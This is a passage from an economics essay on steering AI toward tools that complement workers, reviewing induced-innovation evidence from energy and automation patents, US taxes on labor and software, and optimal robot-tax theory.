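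Acemoglu and colleagues agree that new kinds of work have offset automation in the past, but the process can be slow and some people may not benefit. The earnings of British weavers fell by two-thirds in the early nineteenth century, and wages in Britain recovered only later, as railways, offices and new industries created skilled jobs. In the United States, workers' share of the income generated in manufacturing fell from 74 percent in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. Much of the new work since 1980 has been professional and managerial, requiring more education than the factory and clerical jobs lost to automation. This history is a good reason to help displaced workers, but it is weaker evidence that the market produces the wrong technologies, because the benefits of the right ones could also have been slow to arrive and unevenly shared.

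### Nine proposals

Gans also complains that the policies Acemoglu and colleagues recommend are a "laundry list" with no clear connection to any bias in the market. The table compares their nine proposals with the failures described above.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Failure it could address |
|---|---|---|
| Shape AI in health care and education | Use public spending and insurance rules to create demand for tools that support staff | Developers' business models |
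| Build AI expertise in government | A federal advisory division for other agencies | None directly |
| Direct research grants | Fund work on how people and AI can collaborate | Research prestige |
| Foster competition for excellence | Offer prizes instead of contracts with fixed specifications | None directly |
| Rebalance the tax code | Tax labor and equipment or software equally | Wages above the social cost of labor |
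| Promote private competition | Examine mergers more strictly and stop predatory pricing | Developers' business models |
| Give workers a voice | Involve unions and limit intrusive monitoring | Firms automating to capture rents |
| Discourage "expertise theft" | Give workers and creators rights over AI training on their work | Unpaid use of people's expertise |
| Loosen occupational licensing | Let nurse practitioners, for example, do more of what doctors do | Rents that licensing itself creates |

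Gans's complaint is fair for the proposals on government expertise and prizes, which would help a government steer but give it no reason to. It is too strong for most of the other proposals. The one on expertise theft even passes his own test, because it identifies something the market fails to price. When a company trains a model on its employees' work, the employees help build their own replacement and may get nothing for it. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to asking people to train an apprentice who will take their job.

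Acemoglu and colleagues want to loosen licensing rules so that workers with better tools can take on harder tasks. This would also reduce the rents that doctors and other licensed workers earn, which would weaken the incentive to automate their jobs too soon. But as Gans points out, the licensed workers would lose income, so a policy can correct a market failure without benefiting every worker it affects.

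The larger weakness is that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how much any of the nine policies would change what developers build. Government has a lot of influence in health care and schooling because it pays for about 43 percent of US health spending, or $2.1 trillion in 2023, and 92 percent of spending on schools up to the end of high school, but these figures don't show how developers would respond to that influence.

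### Steering or sharing the gains

Even if the market developed the most productive technologies, many people could end up poorer. One response is to redistribute the gains without steering the technology. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which AI raises the wages of workers it complements and lowers the wages of workers it can substitute for. Suppose total income rises from 100 to 120, with the first group's income going from 60 to 90 and the second group's from 40 to 30. A transfer of 15 would leave the groups with 75 and 45, both more than they had before. The model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate, so the transfer does not reduce output.

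Real transfers do have costs, and governments do not always make them. This is the starting point for Korinek and Stiglitz, whose 2021 version derives the basic result. Let F be total output and let A describe the technology. If a government can move money between people freely, it should pick the technology that maximizes F and then share the proceeds. If it cannot move money at all, each person consumes only what her labor and property earn, and the best technology satisfies

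Σ θᵢ × uᵢ′ × (change in person i's earnings when A changes slightly) = 0

Here θᵢ is the weight the government puts on person i's welfare, and uᵢ′ is how much an extra dollar would improve her life. Because an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor person, the government gives up some output to raise the earnings of poorer people. It could do this by taxing technologies that lower those earnings and subsidizing ones that raise them.

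Suppose a step toward automation earns property owners $3 and costs workers $2. If transfers lose no money, the government should allow the step and have the owners pay the workers at least $2. If a quarter of each dollar is lost in the transfer, owners have to pay about $2.67 to deliver $2, and both groups can still gain. If half is lost, owners have to pay $4, which is more than they gained. Preventing the step may then be better than compensating workers for it.

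In a later version of *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) conclude that steering is worth more when social safety nets are less efficient. They also find that as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefit of steering rises at first, then declines beyond a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

Falling wages have two opposing effects on the value of steering. Workers become poorer, so each extra dollar they earn does more good. But steering works by changing wages, and as wages approach zero there is less to change. In a made-up example, a worker receives $10,000 from the safety net on top of her wage, steering raises the wage by 10 percent, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of her income.

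| Wage | Total income | Gain from steering | Value of an extra dollar | Value of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 | 1 | 4,000 |
| $10,000 | $20,000 | $1,000 | 6.25 | 6,250 |
| $2,000 | $12,000 | $200 | 17.4 | 3,470 |

Steering is worth most in the middle row. In the last row, raising the safety net by $1,000 would do five times as much for the worker as steering does.

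Korinek and Stiglitz argue that as labor loses its economic value, steering should focus less on productivity and more on human well-being. Jobs provide meaning, identity and company as well as pay, and the 2021 version of their paper shows that firms give these benefits too little weight because the market does not price them well. This could be a reason to leave some decisions with people even when a machine would make them equally well. It would not apply to every decision, since much routine judgment is tedious and people may be glad to give it up.

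In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek argues that governments should pursue both steering and redistribution, favoring labor-friendly AI now to gain time while they build new ways to share income. He suggests, among other measures, a universal income that starts small and grows automatically with income from sources other than labor.

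### How much expert work AI can take over

The case for AI that complements people also depends on what AI can do by itself. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues judged that AI was not ready to automate most expert work. They argued that an automated system needs "near-flawless performance almost all the time", while an AI adviser can make mistakes and still be useful because an expert decides what to do with its advice. One of their examples was an AI-run vending machine that customers persuaded to give away PlayStations and stock live fish.

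By December 2026 this premise had become harder to defend for some kinds of work. AI agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Fortune reported in November that Waymo's driverless cars gave more than half a million rides a week, and Waymo calculated that the cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But AI was still unreliable in some settings. California barred the same cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. The premise is more plausible for decisions such as how to treat a cancer patient or plan a lesson, where it is hard to check quickly whether the AI was right.

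Acemoglu and colleagues think it would be foolish to bet everything on AI soon outperforming people at all their work. Acemoglu argues more generally that markets may invest too little in alternatives that would become useful if conditions changed. Tools that complement people could take years to develop, so a society that waited to see whether AI could handle open-ended work might not have them when it needed them. This is a reason to fund some research on AI that complements people, even if AI that replaces them turns out to be better for most tasks.

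However, better AI weakens the argument about wages, because replacing a worker is efficient once software can do her job equally well for less than she could earn elsewhere. Any remaining objection has to rest on how society shares the gains or on the value people place on making the decision themselves.

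## What input prices have done to invention

Taxes and subsidies can steer AI development only if inventors respond to prices. Economists have tested this mostly with fuel and labor, whose prices change often and differ between countries, using patent records to see what inventors were working on at the time. The best studies look for price changes that inventors did not cause, then compare inventors who were more and less exposed to them.

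### Energy prices and energy patents

US inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how strongly energy invention responds to energy prices, and *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) summarized the results. Across 11 technologies, the long-run elasticity was 0.354, so a lasting 10 percent rise in energy prices leads to about 3.5 percent more patenting. More than half of the response comes within five years.

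Popp measured each technology's share of all successful US patent applications instead of the raw number, so that a change in patent law affecting every field would not distort the results. Patenting in most of these technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp argued that inventors had used up the more promising ideas. Later inventors cited the newer energy patents less often, which suggests that those patents were less useful to build on. When he replaced his citation measure with a simple time trend, higher prices appeared to reduce invention, so his main result depends on how well citations measure the opportunities that remained.

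The speed of the response may also be misleading. In an early draft of the study, Popp (1999) suggested that some of the first patents after the oil crisis covered existing ideas that high prices had made worth selling. A larger problem is that all US inventors faced much the same energy prices in a given year, so the effect of prices is hard to separate from the effect of any other national change at the same time.

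Aghion and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing car-industry inventors who faced different fuel prices in the same year. Prices differed because fuel taxes vary between countries and carmakers sell in different places. The study weighted each country's fuel price by the share of an inventor's 1965 to 1985 patents filed there. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, US prices counted for about two-thirds and German prices for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The comparison covered 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counted only inventions with patents in the United States, Europe and Japan, which excludes most trivial ones.

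A 10 percent rise in fuel prices led to about 10 percent more patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars and about 6 percent fewer on combustion engines. The price therefore changed the direction of research as well as the amount. Patents on making combustion engines more fuel-efficient rose by about 2.8 percent (an elasticity of 0.28). Expensive fuel makes saving fuel more valuable, but it also shrinks the market for cars that burn it.

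The same data show how strongly a company's past inventions shape its new ones. A company with twice as many past clean patents filed about 24 percent more new clean patents, other things being equal, and no more dirty ones. A company with twice as many past dirty patents filed about 47 percent more dirty patents, but only 10 percent more clean ones. Other companies' patents mattered too. A company filed 2.7 percent more clean patents when the stock of clean patents in the countries where its inventors worked was 10 percent larger, and 1.7 percent fewer when the stock of dirty patents there was 10 percent larger.

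Because of this path dependence, equalizing current research would not equalize the technologies. In 2005, inventors filed about 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. If the elasticities held for large changes, fuel prices 40 percent higher would have brought both numbers to about 83. Dirty technology would still have had a far larger stock of accumulated knowledge. Aghion and colleagues therefore simulated how both stocks would grow under different carbon taxes, and how much taxes would have to rise for clean technology to overtake dirty.

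Later researchers pointed out that the method does not control for everything else that happens in a company's home country each year. If a government raised fuel taxes while pressing its own carmakers to build electric cars, the tax's estimated effect could include the effect of that pressure.

Patent counts for companies also don't show who does the inventing. In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) followed 873,256 inventors of electricity technology. Between 1990 and 2019, about 30 percent of active energy inventors patented only in clean energy, 60 percent only in fossil fuels or in related areas such as efficient combustion, and 10 percent in both. Inventors new to clean energy produced about half of all clean patents. People who had never patented anything accounted for 32 percent of clean patents, while inventors who had previously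 patented only in fossil fuels or the related areas accounted for 4 percent.

Dugoua and Gerarden then studied how inventors responded to changes in natural gas prices. The shale boom made gas much cheaper in North America after 2009, while limited export capacity kept prices higher elsewhere. A 10 percent rise in gas prices led the average inventor already in clean energy to produce about 5 percent more clean patents. It increased the number of new entrants by up to 6 percent, depending on the kind of entrant and the time allowed. They calculate that a price rise equivalent to charging $51 per ton of carbon dioxide would increase clean patenting by about a quarter, mostly through people already in the field.

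Few people in energy moved between fields, at least over the medium run that Dugoua and Gerarden studied, whereas researchers in Acemoglu's model move freely. A subsidy for AI that complements judgment might likewise spur people already building such tools more than it draws people from automation. AI developers may be able to switch more easily than turbine engineers, though, because both kinds of AI rely on similar methods. Dugoua and Gerarden had to identify inventors by the names on their patent applications, so they probably counted some experienced inventors as new.

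### Wages and automation patents

Economists can run a similar test on machines that replace workers, using wages instead of fuel prices. In *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025), Hémous, Olsen and colleagues measured how makers of industrial machinery respond to the wages their customers pay.

They first had to decide which patents concern automation, since patent offices have no such category for machinery. They searched the text of about 268,000 European patent applications for terms such as "robot", "numerical control" and "labor", then calculated the share of patents containing at least one term in each of roughly 2,100 narrow categories of machinery. If the share exceeded 48 percent, they counted every patent in the category as automation. This threshold picks out about the top 5 percent of the standard patent codes. They classified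 whole categories because two applicants can describe the same invention in different words, which makes the wording of a single patent a weak guide.

The method inevitably misclassifies some patents. Mann and Püttmann used a broader definition and classified 30 percent of machinery patents as automation, compared with 9 percent here. But the narrower measure seems to capture machines that replace people. Between 1980 and 1998, US industries that used more automation-heavy machinery lost more routine work, and their workers' share of income fell further. Some of the lost work involved simple judgment, such as checking whether parts met a set tolerance.

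The next step was to find wage changes that machine makers did not cause. A company that sells robots profits when its customers want to save on labor, and many of those customers are abroad. Suppose two German companies sell factory equipment, and Italy accounts for 30 percent of one company's market and 10 percent of the other's. If Italian wages rise by 10 percent and wages elsewhere stay the same, the average wage rises by about 3 percent among the first company's customers and 1 percent among the second's. If wages drive automation, the first company should file more automation patents than the second. Because both companies are German, a change in German taxes or demand would not explain the difference.

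Hémous and colleagues made this kind of comparison for 3,236 companies, which filed 53.5 percent of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011. They counted only inventions that companies sought to protect in at least two countries. They inferred each company's markets from where it had filed patents between 1971 and 1994, used manufacturing wages in 41 countries, and allowed two years for a wage change to affect patents.

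When the wages of their customers' low-skill workers rose by 1 percent, companies filed 2.2 to 3.6 percent more automation patents in estimates that include wages in a company's home country, and 4.2 to 5.3 percent more in estimates that use only foreign wages. Higher wages for college graduates reduced automation patents by about as much, probably because factories need engineers and technicians to program, run and maintain automated machines, so the machines are less attractive when those workers are expensive. If all wages rose by the same percentage, the two effects would roughly cancel in most versions of the estimate, so the incentive to invent these machines depends mainly on the cost of the workers they replace relative to the cost of the workers they require.

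Low-skill wages had little effect on the same companies' other machinery patents, and the effect was statistically detectable in only one of nine versions of the test. This is strong evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that growing economies pay higher wages and also buy more machinery of every kind. Hémous and colleagues also repeated the analysis 4,000 times, randomly giving each country another country's wage history. The shuffled histories rarely produced effects as large as the real ones, although one of the nine main estimates was no longer significant by this test.

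Path dependence took a different form in automation than in cars. Companies with more automation patents of their own later filed slightly fewer new ones, but they filed more when other inventors in the countries where they did research had produced more automation patents. Hémous and colleagues simulated a 10 percent cut in college graduates' wage advantage from 1995 onward, which made low-skill workers relatively more expensive. In the simulation, automation's share of machinery patents between 1997 and 2011 rose by an average of 4.3 percentage points, and more than half of the increase came from companies learning from each other's inventions. The researchers warn against treating this as a forecast, because the additional automation would itself change wages.

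### Minimum wages and the Hartz reforms

Wages can change for many reasons, so Hémous and colleagues also looked at minimum wages, which governments set directly. When they replaced low-skill wages with minimum wages from 22 countries, the elasticity was about 2. The three estimates that used only foreign minimum wages were less certain, and one was not statistically significant.

Germany's Hartz reforms provided a test in the other direction. Between 2003 and 2005, they cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened rules on temporary work, subsidized the wages of people who had trouble finding jobs and reduced social contributions on low-paid work. Low-skill labor costs stopped growing while high-skill costs kept rising. Hémous and colleagues excluded German companies, which the reforms could have affected in other ways, and compared foreign machine makers that depended more on the German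 market with those that depended less. Before the reforms, the more exposed companies had been increasing their automation patents slightly faster than the others. Afterwards the trend reversed, both in absolute terms and relative to their other machinery patents.

A company with a tenth of its market in Germany had about 27 percent less growth in automation patents between 2005 and 2010 than a company with no German market, a much larger effect than the wage estimates predict. German low-skill wages fell by 12.3 percent relative to high-skill wages and to the rest of the world. For a company with a tenth of its market there, that lowers the relevant average by only about 1.2 percent, which at an elasticity of 2.5 implies about 3 percent fewer patents. Hémous and colleagues describe the two results as consistent, but the 31 percent fall they calculate from their wage estimates would apply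 to a company that sold only in Germany. The reforms also made workers easier to find, which could account for part of the gap. The difference between exposed and unexposed companies narrowed again from 2010, either because the effect was temporary or because of the recession. The German case is therefore better evidence that cheaper labor discourages automation than of the size of the effect.

### How large the effects are

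The table shows what each study implies would happen to a field that starts with 100 patents if the price in the first column rose by 10 percent.

| What becomes 10 percent more expensive | Inventions counted | Patents afterwards | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy in the United States | Energy supply and energy saving | 103 | Popp |
| Natural gas | Clean electricity, by inventors already in the field | 105 | Dugoua and Gerarden |
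| Motor fuel | Electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars | 110 | Aghion and colleagues |
| Motor fuel | Combustion engines | 95 | Aghion and colleagues |
| Customers' low-skill workers | Automation machinery | 121 to 161 | Hémous and colleagues |
| Customers' high-skill workers | Automation machinery | 65 to 86 | Hémous and colleagues |

The automation figures are much higher than the others partly because they cover a narrow group of inventions and only the companies that make them. Many of these companies also started from a low base, since the median one filed two automation patents in 15 years.

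Studies of labor shortages point the same way but suggest a smaller effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) found that countries with faster-aging workforces, where middle-aged factory workers become scarce, produce more patents on robots and computer-controlled machine tools. From their results, Hémous and colleagues calculate an elasticity of about 1.5 with respect to the relative wages of blue-collar workers, which they caution is a back-of-the-envelope figure. Danzer, Feuerbaum and Gaessler (2020) found less automation invention in places where a German policy of assigning immigrants to particular locations increased the supply of workers. San (2023) found that invention shifted toward labor-intensive crops after the 1964 end of the Bracero program, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States. Changes in the supply of workers are useful tests because they are less likely than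 wages to reflect a boom in demand for machines.

In the United States, *The Effect of Labor Cost on Labor-Saving Innovation* (2021) links larger increases in the minimum wage to larger increases in automation patents, especially in states where the minimum affects more of the workforce. Nain and Wang (2025) found that in industries with easily automated tasks, low-skill workers' share of wages tended to fall by 1.2 percentage points when automation patents rose by 10 percent, but they found no significant relationship in other industries. Both results are associations, which on their own are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of machine makers.

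### When human judgment becomes more expensive

These findings pose a problem for anyone who wants AI to complement people. If a pro-worker technology succeeds, employers pay more for human expertise, and developers then have more to gain by replacing it. A policy that protected claims assessors in the short term by raising their pay, limiting their number through licensing or requiring more of their time on each case could have the same effect.

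The incentive comes from what employers pay, which can differ from what workers receive. Some of the Hartz measures, such as wage subsidies and lower social contributions, reduced the cost of hiring people without necessarily reducing their take-home pay. A government could in principle make it cheaper to employ people for their judgment while keeping them well paid, if taxpayers covered the difference.

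Employers can also respond before anyone invents anything. Popp estimates that new inventions account for only about a third of the fall in energy use after energy prices rise. The rest comes from companies using less energy with existing technology. With AI, employers could similarly start by giving more decisions to systems already on the market. According to Fortune (2026), a working paper that Brynjolfsson and co-authors released in February 2026 found that minimum wage increases speed up the adoption of industrial robots in US factories. This is evidence about the machines companies buy rather than the ones inventors create, but changes in what companies buy could be the first effect workers notice.

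A rule that requires a person to take part in a decision still leaves an incentive to economize on that person's time. Before 1990, US rules made most new coal plants install equipment that removed 90 percent of the sulfur from their smoke. Popp describes how inventors then made the equipment cheaper to run but did not improve the share of sulfur it removed. The Clean Air Act of 1990 introduced tradable pollution permits, which gave plants a reason to remove more. Inventors filed fewer patents on the equipment after that, but it removed more sulfur. A rule that a doctor must sign every insurance denial resembles the older requirement because it rewards software that makes signing faster, as at Cigna, but not a better review.

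When human judgment is expensive, developers can also have reason to build tools that assist people rather than replace them. Higher fuel prices encouraged electric cars, which use no fuel, but also made it more profitable to develop engines that use less. Similarly, a hospital with expensive radiologists could buy software that reads scans by itself, or software that helps each radiologist read more scans well and leaves the decision with them. Higher pay for radiologists increases demand for both, and which one developers build depends on how well each works and what the hospital is allowed to use.

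### Why AI may respond differently

The machinery studies cover a period when automation mostly replaced workers without degrees and created work for graduates, so higher graduate wages discouraged automation. AI that diagnoses patients or reviews contracts substitutes for graduates, so higher graduate wages could encourage its development. Invention may well respond to wages in the same way in both cases, increasing when the people it replaces become more expensive and falling when the people it needs do. But the estimated effects of high-skill wages cannot simply be carried over, and even their sign may be wrong for AI.

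AI also needs skilled people to build it, adapt it to a workplace and check its output. Higher pay for radiologists makes diagnostic software more attractive, but higher pay for software engineers makes it more expensive to develop. The average wage of college graduates mixes these two effects, so a study of AI like the one on machinery would need wage data for individual occupations. It would also need a better measure of invention than patents, which cover software poorly.

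Some evidence suggests that pay is not the main influence on which jobs AI affects first. Fortune also describes research from August 2025 in which Brynjolfsson's team found that AI was disproportionately affecting workers aged 22 to 25 in fields such as software engineering and customer service. Junior workers usually earn less than their senior colleagues, so an employer that wanted only to eliminate its most expensive staff would have cut senior workers first. What AI could do well probably mattered more. These findings concern employment, though, and the cost of skilled labor may still have influenced which abilities developers chose to work on.

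Little research has measured whether higher pay for skilled workers has contributed to the development of AI. When the study of machine makers appeared in 2025, the University of Zurich announced that the researchers were calling for work on this question.

A simple calculation suggests that the response could be smaller than it was for machinery. Suppose a company pays a person $10 to decide a case, and a machine can do it for $9. The most that the machine's seller can earn per case is $1. If the person's cost rises by 10 percent, to $11, the seller can earn $2, twice as much as before. Now suppose that software can decide the case for $1. The same increase raises the seller's possible earnings from $9 to $10, or by 11 percent. In general, if w is the cost of the person and c is the cost of the machine, the elasticity of these earnings with respect to w is

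w/(w − c)

If patents rose in proportion to these earnings, elasticities of 2 to 5 would imply that the machines cost between 50 and 80 percent as much as the workers they replaced. That range is plausible for industrial equipment. AI that needs close supervision might fall in the same range, and its developers could be just as sensitive to wages. But where AI can make reliable decisions for a small fraction of a professional's fee, a 10 percent drop in that fee would reduce the reward for replacing the professional by only a little over 10 percent.

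## Taxes on labor, machines and AI

Employers compare what a person and a machine cost after tax, so a government can change which one they choose without changing the technology. Suppose a person can decide a case for 100 and software can decide it for 110. With a 25 percent tax on labor and a 5 percent tax on software, the person costs 125 and the software costs 115.50. The employer saves 9.50 by choosing the software, even though it costs more before tax. The government collects 5.50 instead of 25, a loss of 19.50. Together, the employer and the government are 10 worse off, which is the extra cost of the software before tax.

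The person's pay might also fall. If she accepted 90 instead of 100, she would cost her employer 112.50 including the tax and keep the work. A tax on labor therefore encourages replacement only to the extent that it raises employers' costs instead of lowering workers' pay.

### How the United States taxes people and software

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that taxes take about 25.5 percent of what US employers spend on labor. Most of this is the 15.3 percent payroll tax and an income tax that averages about 10 percent for the workers they considered. The figure rises to 33.5 percent with the welfare benefits that people lose when they find work. The tax on returns from software and equipment was lower, and fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, then to about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform.

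About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous depreciation rules. A company normally deducts the cost of a machine from its taxable income over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct some or all of the cost in the first year. The total deduction stays the same, but the company gets the tax savings sooner.

These rules have changed several times since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), companies could deduct the full cost in the first year from 2018 to 2022, but the share then fell by 20 percentage points a year, to 40 percent in 2025. A law passed that year restored the full deduction permanently. It covers property that companies acquired after January 19, 2025, as the IRS (2026) confirmed in its guidance. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on a corporation's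 prepackaged software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent, and on its equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent. For software bought entirely with borrowed money, the rate is −23.3 percent, which amounts to a subsidy. (These estimates use a different method from the earlier ones, so the two sets do not form a single series.)

Taxes on labor have changed much less. The payroll tax rate is still 15.3 percent, although the cap on earnings subject to its Social Security portion rises with average wages. The 2025 law also made earlier income tax cuts permanent and slightly increased the amount people can earn tax-free.

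Comparing 25.5 percent with 5 percent makes the tax on software look more important than it is. The labor tax applies to a worker's whole pay, but the software tax applies only to the return on the investment. If software loses a share d of its value each year, investors require a return r after tax, and the tax rate is t, then the annual cost of each dollar of software is

d + r/(1 − t)

Acemoglu and colleagues put software's annual depreciation rate, d, at 23.4 percent and the required rate of return, r, at about 4.4 percent. Ignoring changes in software prices, $1,000 of software costs about $278 a year to use with no tax, $280 with a 5 percent tax and $289 with a 20 percent tax. The fall in the tax rate from 20 to 5 percent therefore made software only about 3 percent cheaper to use. A worker who takes home $745 costs her employer $1,000. Most of software's tax advantage comes from the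 tax on labor, so taxing software alone at ordinary rates would do little to remove that advantage.

Depreciation rules matter even less to an employer that rents AI by subscription, because it deducts the fee immediately, as it does wages. Bonus depreciation directly benefits the companies that buy the servers, and the employer gains only if those companies lower their prices.

### Simulated reforms

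Economists usually recommend lower taxes on things whose supply responds strongly to tax. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a 1 percent rise in the after-tax reward increases hours of work by 0.7 percent and capital by 0.65 percent, which alone would justify similar tax rates on both. But they also assume that wages exceed the social cost of labor by about 15 percent, so employers hire too few people even without taxes. In their model, the best rates are therefore lower for labor, at about 18 percent, than for capital, at about 27 percent, whereas the US taxes labor more than capital. Moving from the US rates of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4 percent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent. The welfare gain would be equivalent to a 0.38 percent increase in consumption.

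The best labor tax is slightly lower still, at 16.9 percent, if people respond to higher take-home pay by getting more education. This matters for human judgment, which often takes years of training to acquire.

In the basic model, an automation tax is unnecessary if the other taxes are set at their best rates. If the government could not change those other rates, it could improve the outcome by taxing automation at about 10 percent, but only for tasks where people still have a considerable advantage. In the opening example, this tax would raise the cost of the software from 115.50 to about 127, so the employer would choose the person at 125. Software that cost half as much as the person would still replace her. Because the tax stops only the automation that saves employers little, employment in the simulation rises by 1.1 percent while output falls by 0.1 percent.

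Acemoglu and colleagues also compared the tax cuts on capital between 2000 and the mid-2010s with three other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount.

| Reform, starting from the tax system of 2000 | Rise in employment | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts in capital taxes | 1.0% | $163,000 |
| Cuts in capital taxes plus an automation tax | 2.4% | $67,000 |
| Cut in the labor tax from 25.5% to 21.1% | 3.6% | $46,000 |
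| Lower labor tax and higher capital tax | 5.1% | $32,000 |

These results depend heavily on the elasticity of capital supply, which measures how strongly the supply of capital responds to tax. In comments published with the study, the economist Eric Zwick pointed to earlier estimates of between 6 and 14, roughly ten to twenty times the value in the model. If capital responds that strongly, perhaps by moving abroad, taxing it at 27 percent would be a mistake. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the system is still biased against labor with an elasticity of 1, but that is well below the estimates Zwick cited. Their case for a lower labor tax also weakens if financing problems hold back investment as much as labor market problems hold back hiring, which makes the gains from reform about half as large.

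### What happened when investment became cheaper

Cheaper machines can also lead a company to hire more people. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) used confidential Census data to follow US manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. Bonus depreciation, a tax break that began in 2001, was worth most to plants whose equipment would otherwise have taken many years to deduct. The paper compared the third of plants that benefited most with the rest.

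The plants that benefited most increased their investment by 15.8 percent relative to the others. By 2011, they had 7.8 percent more capital and 9.5 percent more employees. Employment of production workers, the people most likely to operate the machines, rose by 11.5 percent. Average earnings fell by 2.7 percent because the plants hired more young and less educated workers. Productivity did not increase detectably.

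Curtis and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects. Cheaper equipment encourages a plant to replace people with machines, but it also lowers the plant's costs, so the plant sells more and needs more workers and machines. They estimate that this second effect raised the use of all inputs by about 10 percent. Employment of production workers grew slightly more than that, so they appear to have complemented the new machines. Employment of other staff, such as managers and office workers, grew only 8.1 percent, which implies that machines modestly replaced them even as their numbers rose. These employees probably resemble the people who use AI at work more closely than machine operators do.

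Comparisons between plants can overstate the national effect, because a plant that expands may take customers from a rival that then cuts jobs. Curtis and colleagues found similar effects in data for whole industries within states, which include plants that opened or closed. In *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, Garrett, Ohrn and Suarez Serrato found that employment also rose in the counties that benefited most, at a cost of about $53,000 per job, but average earnings did not rise.

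Capital tax cuts also raise employment in the simulations, but at about three times the cost per job that Garrett and colleagues measured. If the local estimate is closer to the truth, the simulations overstate the cost of creating jobs through tax breaks for investment. A cut in labor taxes might still create jobs more cheaply, but no comparable measurement confirms the simulated cost of $46,000 per job.

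Bonus depreciation covers most kinds of equipment, and much of that equipment helps people do their existing work. Software that decides insurance claims might lead insurers to hire fewer people, because lower processing costs do not bring in many more claims. A legal service that became much cheaper could attract many new clients and need more lawyers. Even with more jobs, people would not necessarily make more of the decisions.

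### When theory supports a tax on machines

A theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971) implies that governments should not tax machines, even to help people whom machines replace. As in Korinek and Stiglitz's case of costless transfers, they should instead maximize output and share the proceeds. But the theorem assumes that governments can set enough different taxes to do this, including separate taxes on different kinds of worker. Real governments mostly tax people according to their income and cannot observe how easily each person could have earned more.

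Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and a programmer earns $60. The clerk makes $800 in a 40-hour week, and the government wants to give a generous benefit to people who earn that much. The programmer could qualify by working only about 13 hours, which limits how generous the benefit can be. If a robot tax changed the wages to $22 and $55, the clerk would make $880 and the programmer would have to work 16 hours to earn the same. Cutting hours to qualify would be less attractive to the programmer, so the government could help clerks more. For the tax to be worthwhile, this gain has to outweigh the output lost by using fewer robots.

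Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, used this argument to calculate a temporary robot tax. In their model, robots replace routine workers and make other workers more productive. People choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it later. In a later revision of the paper, the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the third. It then falls to zero, because the routine workers who chose their occupation before the policy began have retired. Later generations of routine workers get less generous help, so that young people have a reason to learn other skills.

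A government might find it hard to stick to this plan. There would be new routine workers each decade who could no longer retrain, and the government would be tempted to extend the tax for them. If young people expected this, fewer of them would learn other skills. The assumption that nobody can change occupation is also extreme, and easier retraining would weaken the case for the tax.

Rebelo and colleagues report that Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2018) reached a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about the economy. Their formulas rely on a few measurable quantities, such as how robots affect wages at different pay levels. With the available estimates, the best robot tax is positive but small, and under some conditions it falls as automation advances. Their framework is static, so it does not cover how a tax affects the skills young people choose to learn.

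Whether the same reasoning supports a tax on AI depends on whose wages AI reduces. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that AI lowers the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers. In their model, as long as cognitive workers are better off, AI narrows the gap between the two groups, and the best policy is to subsidize AI. The best policy becomes a tax when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs, which is roughly when manual workers become better off and more AI starts to widen inequality. A universal basic income would not change this result.

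This policy is designed to reduce inequality and could conflict with the aim of preserving human judgment. The government would subsidize AI just as it began to take over the work of lawyers, analysts and other relatively well-paid professionals. The result also relies on there being only two groups. AI could raise the pay of experienced lawyers while lowering that of junior ones, and a single tax or subsidy would then have mixed effects on inequality.

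Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best long-run robot tax is zero. In their model, business owners respond to the tax by investing less, and over time the harm from lost investment outweighs the benefit of redistribution. They compare only long-run outcomes, so a temporary tax could still help during the transition. They also weight each group's percentage gain by the group's size, with no extra weight for the poor, so a policy can count as best even if displaced workers lose from it.

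### Raising money, sharing gains and redirecting invention

Most of these models take the available technology as given and calculate how much of it companies should use. Changing what developers invent calls for a different kind of tax, which has to make one type of AI less profitable than another. A tax meant to raise money works best if people barely change their behavior in response, whereas this one raises less from the discouraged type as developers move away from it.

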